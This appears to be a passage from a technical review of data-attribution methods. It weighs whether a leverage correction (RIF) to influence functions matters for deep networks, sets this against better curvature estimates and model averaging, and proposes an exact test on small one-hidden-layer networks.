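Rubinstein and Hopkins recommend RIF as "a drop-in replacement" for influence functions across data attribution. In logistic regression, the correction matters most when there are many parameters for each training point, as there are in large networks. If a wide network behaves nearly like its linearization, the convex results apply to it, with the gradients φ_i as features. The underestimation that Basu and colleagues saw and the importance of low-curvature directions in ASTRA are consistent with this view.

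The opposing view is that lost curvature is a minor error in practice. Damping and random projection keep the computed leverages low. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, for example, projecting to 4,000 dimensions limits the average leverage to 0.08. The only direct test of the leverage factor on a deep network found little or no gain, while better curvature estimates and averaging over models each raised the LDS by much more.

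The evidence supports this second view for ranking the training points of image classifiers. For that task, a user would do better to spend extra computation on the curvature matrix and more models. The evidence does not establish the size of the effects, which can determine whether removing a group is predicted to reverse a classification. Low computed leverages are also weak evidence when they are low because of damping.

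Small networks like those of Hong and colleagues would allow a better test. Such a network has one hidden layer of 32 units and about 2,400 parameters, few enough to compute the Gauss–Newton matrix and every leverage exactly. One could remove groups of different sizes, average over many seeds, and compare the size of the predicted and actual changes with and without each correction.
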